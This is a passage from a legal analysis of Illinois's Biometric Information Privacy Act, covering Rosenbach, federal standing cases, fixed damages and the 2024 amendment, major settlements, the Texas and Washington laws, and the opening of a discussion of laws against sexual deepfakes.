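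Loss of control describes other people's injuries less well. Six Flags imagined a visitor who offers his finger willingly, knows why the company wants the scan, and suffers no misuse of the data before the company destroys it. He has agreed to the scan in every way except by completing the form. The court's rule covers him too, although it is difficult to say what control he lost. Excluding him, however, would require evidence about what each visitor knew and wanted, and the cases would again depend on individual facts. Loss of control is therefore best understood as the law's definition of the injury. It fits many of the people it covers, and the law applies it to the rest because that avoids examining each person's circumstances.

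An argument from the Act's purpose underlies the three premises and probably influenced the court most. The court reasoned that because no public authority enforces the Act, companies will have "the strongest possible incentive" to comply only if they are liable before further harm occurs. Making people wait for a compensable injury would defeat a law meant to prevent one. Six Flags had replied that legislators do not always want people to enforce privacy rules in court, since some Illinois privacy laws, including 2007 rules on taking schoolchildren's fingerprints, have no private right of action. But school districts answer to other public bodies, while a private company that ignored BIPA's notice rule would have answered to nobody without private lawsuits. The court's additional claim that compliance "should not be difficult" and would cost little compared with the harm it prevented is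 weaker, because the court cited no evidence about either the cost or the harm.

### What the claimant no longer has to prove

Suppose a thief used Alexander's thumbprint to get into a bank account. In a negligence suit, Alexander would have to show that the print came from Six Flags rather than another company that had scanned the same thumb, that the thief used it, that he lost money as a result, and that the loss was a foreseeable consequence of Six Flags' carelessness. Hartzog explains that claimants rarely manage this because criminals pool stolen data or keep it for years to avoid suspicion, and people often have no idea who wronged them.

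Under *Rosenbach*, Alexander can bring a BIPA claim without showing that anyone misused the print, that he lost money or suffered distress, or that the scan led to either. Because the claim does not depend on a separate loss, the two ordinary tests of causation do not apply. It does not matter whether a loss would have happened anyway, or whether it was too remote from the scan for the company to be responsible.

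Several things remain to be proved:

- This defendant collected the data, and the data was his. At a park gate that is obvious. The users who sued Samsung over its Gallery app failed on this point.
- The company had no valid release. This is usually easy to establish, since a company that has a signed form will produce it.
- The company was at fault, if he wants liquidated damages, meaning a sum fixed by the statute and payable without measuring the loss. He must show that it violated the Act negligently, or, for the higher sum, recklessly or intentionally.

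To recover damages under BIPA, a claimant has to prove fault. Rosenbach told the court that BIPA "is not a strict liability statute", meaning one that makes a company liable however careful it was. But the damages provisions cover a company that "negligently violates a provision", so the carelessness presumably concerns compliance with the Act and not the risk of an injury. A park that installed fingerprint scanners without finding out what Illinois law required would struggle to defend itself on that test, even if its data security were excellent. As Six Flags noted, the provisions on court orders and legal fees mention no state of mind, so a claimant who only wants the company to delete her data may not have to prove fault.

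A claimant also has to prove causation if she asks for more than the fixed sum. The Act allows her liquidated damages or actual damages, whichever are greater. If she says that a stolen fingerprint cost her $40,000, she has to prove the loss and trace it to the defendant's violation, with all the difficulties just described. Under *Rosenbach*, she can still sue without that evidence, but she can't recover the $40,000.

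### Does a missing form injure anyone?

Business groups objected that this treats paperwork errors as injuries. Six Flags predicted "an army of private attorneys general" searching for harmless defects, such as a notice that failed to say how long the company would keep the data. The Internet Association (2018), which represented more than 40 technology companies, told the court that lawyers were already deliberately leaving harm out of their complaints. Harm differs from person to person, and such differences can stop thousands of people from suing as a group. The association had an interest in the outcome, since its members Facebook and Google were defendants in BIPA cases at the time. Its observation about tactics is still plausible, because lawyers have good reason to leave out harm that the Act doesn't require them to prove.

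In 2016, a federal judge in Illinois considered a case about a company that kept a customer's fingerprint after her rental ended. Nobody had disclosed the print or put it at risk of disclosure. "It was simply retained," the judge wrote, and asked how that could be an injury.

Privacy scholars have given several replies, some of which support *Rosenbach* more than others. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argue that courts should treat the increased risk of future misuse, and the anxiety it causes, as harms in themselves. They were writing about data breaches, where a thief already has the data. Hartzog quotes their example of a hacker who waits until someone in a victim's family falls ill and then runs up medical bills in the victim's name. A thumbprint stored securely on a company's server carries a smaller risk, but that risk lasts as long as the company keeps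 the print, and a person cannot reset a thumbprint.

Ryan Calo's *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011) divides privacy harm into subjective harm, in which a person perceives that someone is observing her against her wishes, and objective harm, in which someone uses information about her against her, unexpectedly or under coercion. This helps explain why a person can be harmed without losing money. Rosenbach's dismay on learning about the scan would probably count. But Calo separates harm from violation, and a face scan that its subject never discovers and nobody uses seems to fall into neither category. On his account, the company may have wronged her without yet harming her. A legislature can still forbid the wrong, but the court's statement that the injury is "real and significant" becomes harder to defend when applied to every member of a large group.

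Hartzog comes closest to the court's view. He reads *Rosenbach* and a federal decision against Facebook as establishing that collecting biometric data without notice and consent is an injury because it offends a person's dignity and autonomy. He adds that most intrusions are small and do their damage by accumulating, and that American privacy law was not built for that kind of harm. Both points are persuasive about companies that gather data secretly. But he also argues that consent does not work, because people click "I agree" without reading, companies design the screens to get them to agree, and many people have too much to lose by refusing. If he is right, a signed release often gives people very little control, so a company that fails to get one often deprives them of very little.

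Hartzog concludes that private lawsuits are necessary but that the law also needs limits that apply regardless of what people have agreed to. A defender of *Rosenbach* can accept his criticism by relying less on injury and more on deterrence. A driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing has hurt nobody, yet few people think the fine is unjust. But that fine goes to the state, whereas under BIPA the defendant pays the claimant, and paying someone who lost nothing needs a further justification. In Illinois, the justification is that nobody would enforce the rule without the payment.

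### The harm question in federal court

The Illinois Supreme Court has final authority over what an Illinois statute means, but it cannot decide which cases a federal court may hear. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to genuine disputes, so a claimant there must have standing. She must show that she suffered an injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a ruling in her favour could remedy it. State courts may apply a more lenient test, and Illinois courts do. A claimant can therefore be "aggrieved" under BIPA without having an injury that a federal court will recognise.

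The modern test comes from *Spokeo v. Robins*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2016. Spokeo ran a people search engine. Thomas Robins said that its report on him violated the federal law on credit reports and contained many errors that hurt his search for work. The justices held that an injury must be "concrete", meaning that it actually exists, even when a statute gives the claimant a right to sue. The injury need not be tangible. Courts should ask whether it resembles a harm for which people could traditionally sue, and should give weight to the legislature's judgment. But a "bare procedural violation", such as reporting the wrong zip code, is not enough. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Robins had standing, and the lower court later found that he did.

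In *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit treated an unconsented face scan as more like an invasion of privacy than a wrong zip code. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature measured the faces in uploaded photographs and compared them with stored templates of its users to suggest a name for each face. Three Illinois users sued under BIPA. The judges asked whether the Act protects a concrete interest or only a procedure, and then whether the alleged violations had harmed that interest or put it at material risk.

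The court contrasted two of its earlier cases. A man who received unwanted marketing texts had standing because the texts disturbed the privacy that the statute protected. A man whose parking receipt unlawfully showed his card's expiry date did not, because nobody else had seen the receipt. The court found Facebook's conduct closer to the texts. Since BIPA protects people against the collection and use of their biometric data without consent, violating it was itself the harm. The court also considered what a template made possible. Facebook could use it to find a person in any of the hundreds of millions of photographs uploaded each day, and someone might eventually use it to identify her in street surveillance footage or to unlock her phone.

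The Ninth Circuit went too far when it wrote that "similar conduct is actionable at common law" (judge-made law). As Ana's case showed, the tort of intrusion upon seclusion does not fit well when a face is scanned in a public place. Six Flags had also cited Illinois decisions requiring proof of anguish or another actual injury for that tort. But *Spokeo* requires only a close relationship to a traditional harm, and secretly recording someone's face is closer to spying than to misprinting a receipt.

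The Seventh Circuit's *Christine Bryant v. Compass Group U.S.A., Inc* (2020) extended this to someone who knew about the scan. Christine Bryant worked at a call centre whose cafeteria had vending machines that took no cash. She set up an account with her fingerprint during her induction and used it regularly. She knew that the machines' owner, Compass, was storing the print and why. She complained that she had never received the written disclosures or signed a release.

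Bryant sued in state court, where *Rosenbach* guaranteed her a claim. Compass moved the case to federal court. To keep it there, Compass had to argue that its own customer had suffered a concrete injury, while Bryant's lawyers argued that she had not, reversing the usual roles. The trial judge agreed with Bryant and sent the case back to state court, but the Seventh Circuit reversed. Chief Judge Diane Wood borrowed a distinction that Justice Clarence Thomas had drawn in *Spokeo* between a person's own rights and rights that belong to the public. She reasoned that Compass had invaded Bryant's "private domain", much as a trespasser would, and a landowner can sue a trespasser who causes no damage. Wood also reached the same result by treating the missing disclosures as the injury, since the Act required them so that people could decide whether to consent.

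But the Seventh Circuit found no standing for Bryant's separate claim that Compass had failed to publish a retention policy, according to *Seventh Circuit Weighs In on Article III Standing*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. *Rosenbach* makes no such distinction, so an Illinois court can hear a claim about an unpublished policy that a federal court would refuse to hear.

Other federal judges had given more weight to what the claimant knew. In *Santana v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2017), the plaintiffs had agreed to have their faces scanned into a basketball video game and had sat still for about 15 minutes during the scan. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found only a bare procedural violation and held that they had no standing. The two courts would probably agree about Alexander Rosenbach and Facebook's users, but they differ over people who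 knowingly agreed to a scan without signed consent.

In 2021 the US Supreme Court tightened the test in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and those people had standing because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 lacked standing because the false flag had stayed in the company's files, which the justices, by five votes to four, compared to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. The risk of TransUnion sending the reports later was not enough to support a claim for damages.

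*TransUnion* weakens some of the reasoning in the biometric cases. Thomas repeated his distinction there, but in dissent, so Wood's comparison with trespass now has less authority. The Ninth Circuit's predictions about street cameras and locked phones now look like risks that have not materialised. A company might also argue that an unused template on its server, like an unsent letter in a drawer, harms no one.

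The comparison is imperfect, though, because a false statement damages a reputation only when somebody reads it, while an intrusion is complete when it happens. The *TransUnion* majority named intrusion upon seclusion as an example of an intangible but concrete harm. On that view, taking the scan is the injury, whatever happens to it afterwards. Federal courts have continued to decide BIPA consent cases since *TransUnion*, including the 2026 rulings on Samsung's app and Union Pacific's freight yards.

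*TransUnion* limits Congress more than it limits Illinois. A state legislature can define an injury and rely on the state's own courts to hear the cases. Congress can write the same rule, but federal courts will turn away claimants whose injury they do not consider concrete. Thomas suggested in his dissent that these claimants might take their federal claims to state courts instead, and that companies could not then move the cases to federal court.

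### One face scan, three lawsuits

Suppose Ana's shop were in Illinois, and a camera scanned her face and the shop stored the template, but nothing else ever happened. Her lawyer could plead negligence, a violation of BIPA's consent rule in state court, or the same violation in federal court.

| | Negligence | BIPA in state court | BIPA in federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop did | Failed to take reasonable care | Collected a scan of her face geometry without a written release | The same |
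| Injury | A loss that courts recognise, which she does not have | The violation itself | A concrete injury; the Seventh and Ninth Circuits have accepted an unconsented collection |
| Causation | The scan caused the loss | No link to a later loss, unless she claims actual damages | The violation caused the concrete injury, which normally happens at the same moment |
| Fault | Carelessness about the risk of harm | Negligence or worse, for liquidated damages | The same |
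| Likely result | Dismissed | Goes ahead | Probably goes ahead |

Ana probably could not get into federal court by suing alone, because a claim over one scan is worth too little. Compass moved Bryant's case there because she was suing on behalf of at least 1,000 people. Federal courts can hear large class actions if more than $5 million is at stake and at least one class member is from a different state than the defendant. If Ana sued on behalf of all the shop's customers, the shop could try the same move, but it would have to argue that its cameras had injured them.

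If the federal judge then found no concrete injury, the case would normally go back to state court and continue under *Rosenbach*. If Ana had filed in federal court herself, the judge would dismiss the case, and she would have to start again in state court, if the deadline for suing had not passed.

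## Fixed damages and their effect on companies

Under *Rosenbach*, a person scanned without consent can sue without proving any loss. A court must still decide how much to award someone who may have lost nothing, so the Illinois General Assembly fixed the sums in advance. Section 20 of BIPA, *Right of action*, lets a claimant who wins recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or her actual damages if those are greater. She may also recover her lawyers' fees, and the court may order the company to change its practices.

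With fixed damages, a court doesn't have to put a value on a stored thumbprint. Fixed damages also make cases worth bringing, since no lawyer would take on a claim for the penny of damage that the trial judge in *Rosenbach* mentioned. And because the sum is the same for everyone, a court can award it to thousands of people without hearing from each of them. The drawback is that the award doesn't reflect how much each person was harmed, so a shopper who never minded the scan gets the same $1,000 as one who was distressed by it.

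### Why $1,000?

Legislators also use fixed sums to deter. A company that breaks a rule often gets away with it, because nobody notices or nobody sues. If it pays only for the harm it did, and only on the occasions when somebody catches it, breaking the rule is cheap. Economists correct for this with a simple formula:

penalty = harm ÷ chance of being held liable

Suppose scanning a customer's face without consent does $50 of harm (an invented figure) and only one in 20 shops that break the rule has to pay. The formula gives a penalty of $50 ÷ 0.05, or $1,000 per person. If courts awarded only $50, a shop that scanned 10,000 people would do $500,000 of harm but, with a 5% risk of having to pay, would lose only $25,000 on average. It would save money by ignoring the law whenever asking for consent cost more than $25,000. At $1,000 per person, the shop would risk paying $10 million, and its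 average cost would rise to $500,000, the same as the harm. The formula can also justify a higher penalty for deliberate violations, because a company that knows it is breaking the law will probably take more care to hide it. If only one in 100 such companies has to pay, the penalty for the same $50 of harm would be $5,000.

Illinois legislators barely discussed the bill, and there is no sign that they did this calculation. The right figure also depends on enforcement. If half of the offending shops had to pay, the formula would give only $100.

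Enforcement of BIPA has increased sharply. Ferrero, in *Identifiable to Whom?*, a 2025 article in the University of Chicago's law review, dates the first lawsuits to 2015, seven years after the Act took effect. Meisel (2023), in *Court rulings supercharge Illinois’ strongest-in-nation biometric privacy law*, a report for the news service Capitol News Illinois, counted more than 2,000 lawsuits between about 2018 and March 2023, and Ferrero puts the total since 2018 at several thousand. For the Act's first seven years, companies risked damages of $1,000 a violation but had almost no chance of having to pay them. That chance is now substantial, at least for large employers and technology companies, though the sums have stayed the same.

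Under the formula, a company pays for the harm it does, which suits activities that legislators are willing to tolerate at a price. If they want to stop unconsented scanning, the penalty has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule, again divided by the chance of being held liable. For an employer, this may be very little. If getting a signed release costs $5 per worker and one offender in 20 has to pay, a penalty above $100 per worker should be enough. A company that scans millions of strangers' photographs, however, could never get their consent, so obeying the rule would mean giving up the business.

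### One finger, thousands of scans

These examples count one violation per person. The Act allows damages "for each violation", and two Illinois Supreme Court rulings in February 2023 together made that wording frightening to employers.

The first ruling set the deadline for suing, which BIPA does not specify. Businesses argued for one year, but in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* the Illinois Supreme Court applied the state's catch-all limit of five years, as Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve For Defendants* (2023) explains. The second ruling, the same court's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), involved Latrina Cothron, a manager at a White Castle restaurant who had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use the work computer. An outside company checked each scan. According to her complaint, White Castle first asked for her consent in 2018, a decade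 after BIPA required it.

White Castle argued that it could collect a given fingerprint only once. On that view, Cothron's claim arose in 2008, with the first scan after the Act took effect, and she had sued too late. Cothron answered that each scan was a new violation with its own deadline. The justices agreed with her by four votes to three. They reasoned that the machine had to capture her fingerprint again each time to compare it with the stored one. They also found White Castle's position flawed because the company already had her print before 2008, so the scan it wanted to treat as the first violation was itself a routine check.

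Justice David Overstreet, dissenting, compared the scans to telling someone your middle name, which you disclose only the first time you say it. White Castle already had Cothron's print after the first scan, so later scans took nothing more from her.

Overstreet is more persuasive on harm. A person loses no further control over her fingerprint when the same finger is scanned for the five-thousandth time. But the majority could reply that no further harm was needed, because under *Rosenbach* the violation itself was the injury. In a negligence case, the size of the loss limits what the defendant pays, however many careless acts led to it. A law without a harm element lacks that limit, so its drafters have to say what counts as one violation, which the Illinois legislature did not do in 2008.

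White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion if Cothron could sue on behalf of as many as 9,500 current and former employees. That is about $1.8 million each. At $1,000 a violation, it amounts to roughly 1,800 violations per employee, or fewer than two per working day over five years. If one offender in 20 has to pay, $1.8 million is the right penalty under the deterrence formula only if the scanning did each employee about $90,000 of harm, and nobody claimed harm close to that amount.

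The majority was uneasy about the figure too. It pointed out that a winning claimant "may" recover the fixed sums, which suggests that a judge can award less. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, called this discretion a "safety valve". The majority also found nothing in the Act to suggest that legislators wanted to bankrupt companies, and it invited the legislature to make its intentions clear.

### From $5 million to $1,000

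The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation of the consent rule, and that person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". A parallel clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 740. Civil Liabilities § 14/20. Right of action*, covers repeated disclosure to the same recipient.

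A warehouse worker who clocks in and out by fingerprint for each shift and lunch break would scan her finger 5,000 times over five years of 250 working days each. The table shows the most she could claim in fixed damages, assuming for the earlier law that a court awarded the full sum for every scan.

| | Negligent violation | Intentional or reckless violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the amendment, collection only | $5 million | $25 million |
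| Before, if every scan also went to an outside company | $10 million | $50 million |
| After the amendment, collection only | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| After, if the scans also went to an outside company | $2,000 | $10,000 |

In the last row, collection and disclosure count as separate violations, which is the natural reading of the two clauses. Disclosing the data to a second recipient would presumably add another recovery, as would switching from fingerprints to face scans.

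The amendment brought damages much closer to a level the deterrence formula could support, but it also weakened the incentive to stop after the first violation. Once an employer has scanned a worker's finger without consent, the next 4,999 scans add nothing to the fixed damages she can claim. Federal judges had warned in Cothron's case that companies would have little reason to correct themselves if later violations had no consequences. Companies still have some reasons to do so. Each new employee adds another $1,000, a court can order the company to stop, and an employer that continues after a complaint will find it harder to argue that the violation was only negligent. Damages are five times higher if it was reckless or intentional.

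### Does the amendment cover older cases?

The legislators did not say whether their amendment applied to lawsuits already under way. Most state and federal trial judges who considered the question decided that it did not, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. Under Illinois law, the answer depends on whether a change is "substantive", meaning it alters people's rights and duties, or "procedural", a category that includes most changes to remedies. Only procedural changes apply to pending cases. Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* reports a judge's remark during oral argument that "billions of dollars of consequences" seemed to depend on the label.

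Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times at its freight yards. At $5,000 a scan, his claim was worth $7.5 million. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), decided on 1 April together with two other workers' cases, the Seventh Circuit limited him to one recovery. Chief Judge Michael Brennan reasoned that the amendment was procedural, and so applied to pending cases, because the legislature had changed only section 20, on remedies, and had left the duties in section 15 alone.

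One trial judge had written that whether a company injured someone once or more than a thousand times seemed plainly a matter of substance. Brennan replied that *Cothron* had decided only when claims arise for the purpose of the filing deadline, and had not interpreted the word "violation" in section 20. That distinction is less clear than he suggested, since he conceded that the *Cothron* majority sometimes used "claim" and "violation" interchangeably. His argument that judges have discretion over damages is stronger. If judges could always award less than the fixed sums, Clay had never been entitled to $7.5 million, and the amendment removed only the possibility of that award. The amendment did not change the filing deadline, so a worker can still sue over recent scans even if the first one was many years ago.

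*Clay* does not bind Illinois courts. When a federal court applies state law and the state's highest court has not ruled on the question, it predicts how that court would rule, and state courts can disagree. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question and might take a different approach. Until one of them does, a state trial judge with a case from before August 2024 can follow *Clay* or the earlier trial rulings. The warehouse worker could claim up to $5 million under the earlier rulings but only $1,000 under *Clay*. Experts still expect *Clay* to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

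The ruling may also send some defendants back to state courts, which it does not bind. Federal courts generally hear a single person's claim under state law only if more than $75,000 is at stake. A claim for 1,500 scans easily met that threshold, but a claim limited to one recovery does not. The Seventh Circuit told the trial judges that they might have to reconsider whether they could hear the cases. A company that won in federal court could then have to argue the same point again before a state judge.

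### What companies have paid

The first BIPA case to reach a jury was also about truck drivers' fingerprints, at yards owned by another railway, BNSF. In October 2022 the jurors found for the drivers, and the award came to $228 million, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 people. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2023* (2023) reports that the judge threw out the award the following summer because damages are discretionary under *Cothron*. BNSF then settled for $75 million, about $1,600 a driver before lawyers' fees.

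Most defendants have settled before trial. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million over its photo-tagging feature, and Meisel reports that claimants received cheques for $397 in May 2022. Its sister company Instagram settled for $68.5 million. In *Rivera v. Google*, the Google Photos case, the claimants lost in federal court because they had not shown a concrete injury. They then went to a state court, which did not require one, and Google settled for $100 million in 2022.

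A payment of $397 is well below the lowest sum in the Act. Settlements are always discounted for the risk of losing, and the lawyers take their share before the rest is divided among the people who file claims. According to a report critical of the law, carried by the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9, lawyers typically take about a third of a settlement and have together earned hundreds of millions of dollars. But in the Facebook case, the judge allowed them $97.5 million, or 15%.

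Clearview AI could not pay anywhere near this much. The company copies photographs from public websites, measures the faces with AI, and sells a search engine that uses a picture of a stranger to find others of the same person. People across the country sued. The mediator, a retired judge, concluded that Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars, so the two sides agreed on a payment equal to a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at its January 2024 valuation. Nobody would receive anything until Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange, unless a court-appointed official sold the stake or demanded a share of revenue instead.

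Two members of the class objected to the deal, pointing out that the people whose faces Clearview had taken would earn more if it took more faces. The Seventh Circuit did not regard this as a fatal flaw, because the objection depended on privacy claims that no court had tested and the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated (*In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, 2026). But on 13 July it threw out the trial judge's approval because nobody had negotiated solely for the class members who received the least. The settlement gave ten shares to each person in Illinois, five to each person in California, New York or Virginia, and one to everyone else.

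Those ratios are a rare attempt to estimate the monetary value of a statute like BIPA. Everyone in the case complained of the same conduct, but their legal claims differed. People in Illinois had a law that set a fixed sum, those in the three other states had claims that fit the conduct less well, and the rest relied mainly on unjust enrichment, a general claim that a company has profited unfairly at someone's expense. The lawyers valued an Illinois claim at ten times a claim from the last group. The appeals court thought the lawyers might well have ranked the groups correctly, but it could not judge the size of the gaps because the groups had not had separate negotiators.

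### What companies have changed

Settlements show that the Act costs companies money, but they do not show that companies now ask for consent. A researcher could measure the Act's effect on consent by comparing employers that use fingerprint clocks in Illinois with similar ones in Indiana or Wisconsin, and counting how many had signed releases from their workers before and after *Rosenbach*. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

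According to Cothron, White Castle ignored the consent rule for ten years and began to comply in 2018, as lawsuits under the Act were multiplying. This fits the idea that companies respond more to the chance of having to pay than to the existence of a rule, although one employer is weak evidence.

Other companies have withdrawn features or kept products out of some states. Ferrero cites Meta's decision in May 2022 to disable some of its filters, which alter faces in pictures and video, for users in Illinois and Texas. Sony did not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises its owners' faces, in Illinois. Both supporters and critics of the Act can use these examples. The Act allows face scans with written consent, so a company that pulls a feature has decided that asking is impractical or that the penalty for a mistake is too high. Pulling a feature protects people who never signed up but are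 caught on camera, whose consent may be impossible to get, but if the feature scans only the user's own face, she loses something she might gladly have agreed to.

Clearview changed the most, but fixed damages were not the direct cause. In 2022 it settled a separate case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The settlement permanently barred it from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors. The class action also put pressure on Clearview. Government contracts "had dried up during the litigation", according to a court filing quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. But damages of $1,000 a face are little threat to a company that could not pay a fraction of the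 total, and a court order can stop such a company even if it has no money.

### The quarrel over costs

The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), which argues for business interests in court, calls the Act a "windfall". Mark Denzler, who heads the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, told Meisel that settlements would take billions of dollars that could have gone into investment or wages. He also said that a car company had decided to stop testing self-driving vehicles in Illinois because of *Cothron*. He did not name the company, and Meisel's article appeared less than two weeks after the decision, so this is a report of one conversation, not a measured effect. Danielle Kays, a lawyer who defends companies against BIPA claims, said that the vast majority of the lawsuits do not involve anyone hacking, stealing or selling data, which is easier to check.

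Supporters of the Act accept that, and reply that the law exists to prevent such things. Ann Williams, the representative who led on the issue in the Illinois House, said that compliance is "not difficult" and that without large damages, big technology companies would treat violations as a cost of doing business. She added that many claimants' lawyers were not asking for damages per scan. The ACLU of Illinois, which helped design the Act, saw no urgent need to change it.

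Both sides are partly right. Williams is right about a company the size of Meta, for which a few dollars per user would not matter much. But most BIPA defendants have been employers, many of them small, and their typical violation was a missing form for a time clock. For them, the deterrence formula suggests that a much lower sum would be enough. An obvious change would be to scale damages to the defendant's size or to what it saved by not complying, though claimants would then have to prove these.

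Kays also proposed giving companies a period to correct a violation after someone pointed it out. This would help employers who had never heard of the Act, but it would also let every other company wait for a complaint before complying, without penalty, which is roughly what happened between 2008 and 2015. A narrower version might work, such as one that only small employers could use, and only once.

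The 2024 amendment was close to a compromise that Republican representative Jeff Keicher had proposed the year before. His bill would have allowed electronic consent and required consent only for the first collection. The legislature allowed electronic consent but limited the damages instead of requiring consent only once.

### Texas and Washington

Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws, but they leave enforcement to the state rather than letting people like Cothron sue. Comparing these states with Illinois should show what private lawsuits add.

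The core of the Texas law has been in force since 2009, and amendments dealing with AI took effect in January 2026. The law requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing their biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, though the consent need not be written. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, without showing that anyone suffered harm. Texas made little use of the law for more than a decade, but in 2022 it sued Meta over face recognition on Facebook, and later that year it sued Google. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion and Google in May 2025 for $1.375 billion, although the Google settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

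Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled for roughly $50 per resident in Illinois and about $45 per resident in Texas. The Illinois money went to users and their lawyers, while the Texas money went to the state. A public authority that can seek large penalties can therefore cost a giant company about as much as a class action can. Meta also switched off its filters in both states, which suggests that the prospect of a state lawsuit worried it as much as private lawsuits did.

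However, Texas has relied on a few very large cases, and it sued Meta only after private claimants in Illinois had spent years establishing what Facebook did with photographs. An attorney general is unlikely to sue a restaurant over its fingerprint time clock, but Illinois workers have brought thousands of such cases. Critics and supporters of the Act disagree over whether these cases are its main fault or its main achievement.

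Washington's 2017 law is weaker. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and it excludes data generated from audio recordings and from the photographs and video that most face recognition uses. This helps explain how a building in Spokane can scan every visitor's face. In 2023 the state added the My Health My Data Act, which covers biometric data. Ferrero notes that commentators have likened it to BIPA. People can sue under the act, but only through the state's consumer protection law, which still requires an injury to their "business or property". Somebody whose face was scanned in a lobby would have trouble proving one. Washington has had nothing like the settlements in Illinois or Texas.

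### Apple and the limits of the amendment

The amendment does little for a company with millions of users. On 5 June 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel allowed a lawsuit over Apple's Photos app to proceed as a class action, which the claimants estimate could cover as many as 6.5 million people. Even at one recovery each, the fixed damages for a class that size would be $6.5 billion if Apple was negligent and $32.5 billion if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

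9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos' face recognition* describes three groups of claimants. The largest covers Illinois citizens whose own Apple device has placed a photograph of them in one of the app's albums of people since September 2016. The other two are narrower and depend on the use of iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple argued that each user's choices and labels would need separate proof, and that some named claimants should leave the case because lawyers had recruited them. Judge Rosenstengel rejected both arguments. On 30 July the Seventh Circuit declined to hear an appeal (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*).

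The claimants have not won yet. In September Rosenstengel refused to end the case but removed some people from it, so the estimate of 6.5 million people may now be too high. She left open whether a faceprint is a biometric identifier. If Apple settled for $650 million, as Facebook did, each of the 6.5 million would get $100 before fees.

If Apple went to trial and lost, a judge would have to choose an award between nothing and $32.5 billion. Under the guidance in *Cothron*, the award should compensate people fairly and deter future violations without destroying the business. Apple could survive paying $6.5 billion, so the last condition would hardly help it. The judge would have to decide how much fairly compensates someone whose phone sorted her holiday pictures, and how much would deter one of the richest companies in the world. The fixed sums were supposed to make those decisions unnecessary.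 Because judges now treat the sums as a maximum, they have to make those decisions anyway, after the claimants have won without having to prove any harm.

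## Laws against sexual deepfakes and unauthorised copies of a voice or face

BIPA gives Ana little help with the fake nude in the group chat. The Act governs scans of faces but excludes ordinary photographs, and whoever made the picture started from one. Two newer kinds of law address her problem more directly. One forbids publishing a sexual deepfake, and sometimes making one. The other gives people control over digital copies of their voice or face, whatever the copies show them doing.

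Laws against sexual deepfakes and unauthorised copies of a voice or face are part of a wider change in how governments deal with harmful material online. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) studied 409 laws and policies from around the world and found that activity rose from 11 measures in 2016 to 71 in 2025. Earlier measures relied heavily on broad bans on "false information", while recent ones more often name a particular harm, such as deepfakes or intimate images published without consent. Officials have much less to decide under a ban on publishing fake nudes than under a ban on false information, which requires them to judge what is false, though how much less depends on the drafting.

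### The parts of the offence

The main U.S. federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly use an online service to publish a "digital forgery", its term for a sexual deepfake. Prosecutors must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and most of these elements also appear in state laws and other countries' laws.

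The picture must show an identifiable person, meaning someone who appears in it and whose face or other distinguishing feature is visible. Ana meets this test because her face is visible. Deepfakes often put one person's face on existing footage of another, and C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that acts for victims, points out that such a picture usually has two victims. The second is the woman whose body is shown, often an adult performer. She has lost control over how her body and her work are used, but the Act protects her only if a birthmark, tattoo or similar feature identifies her.

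The Act covers only intimate content. Congress borrowed the definition from an earlier statute, and Willkie (2025), another law firm, summarises it as adult genitals, the pubic area, the anus, female nipples, or sexually explicit conduct. A fake picture of Ana in underwear therefore falls outside the Act. The equivalent offences in England and Wales would probably cover it, because they treat a person wearing only underwear as being in an "intimate state".

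The Act also requires the picture to be realistic. A reasonable person looking at it "as a whole" must be unable to tell it from an authentic one, so a cartoon does not count. The test depends on the picture, not on what its recipients know. If all eight people in the group chat knew that Ana's picture was fake, that could defeat a defamation claim, but it should make no difference here. However, someone who prints "AI-generated" across the picture can argue that a reasonable viewer would know it was not authentic. If a court accepted that argument, anyone could avoid the Act by adding a caption, even though the picture would humiliate Ana almost as much.

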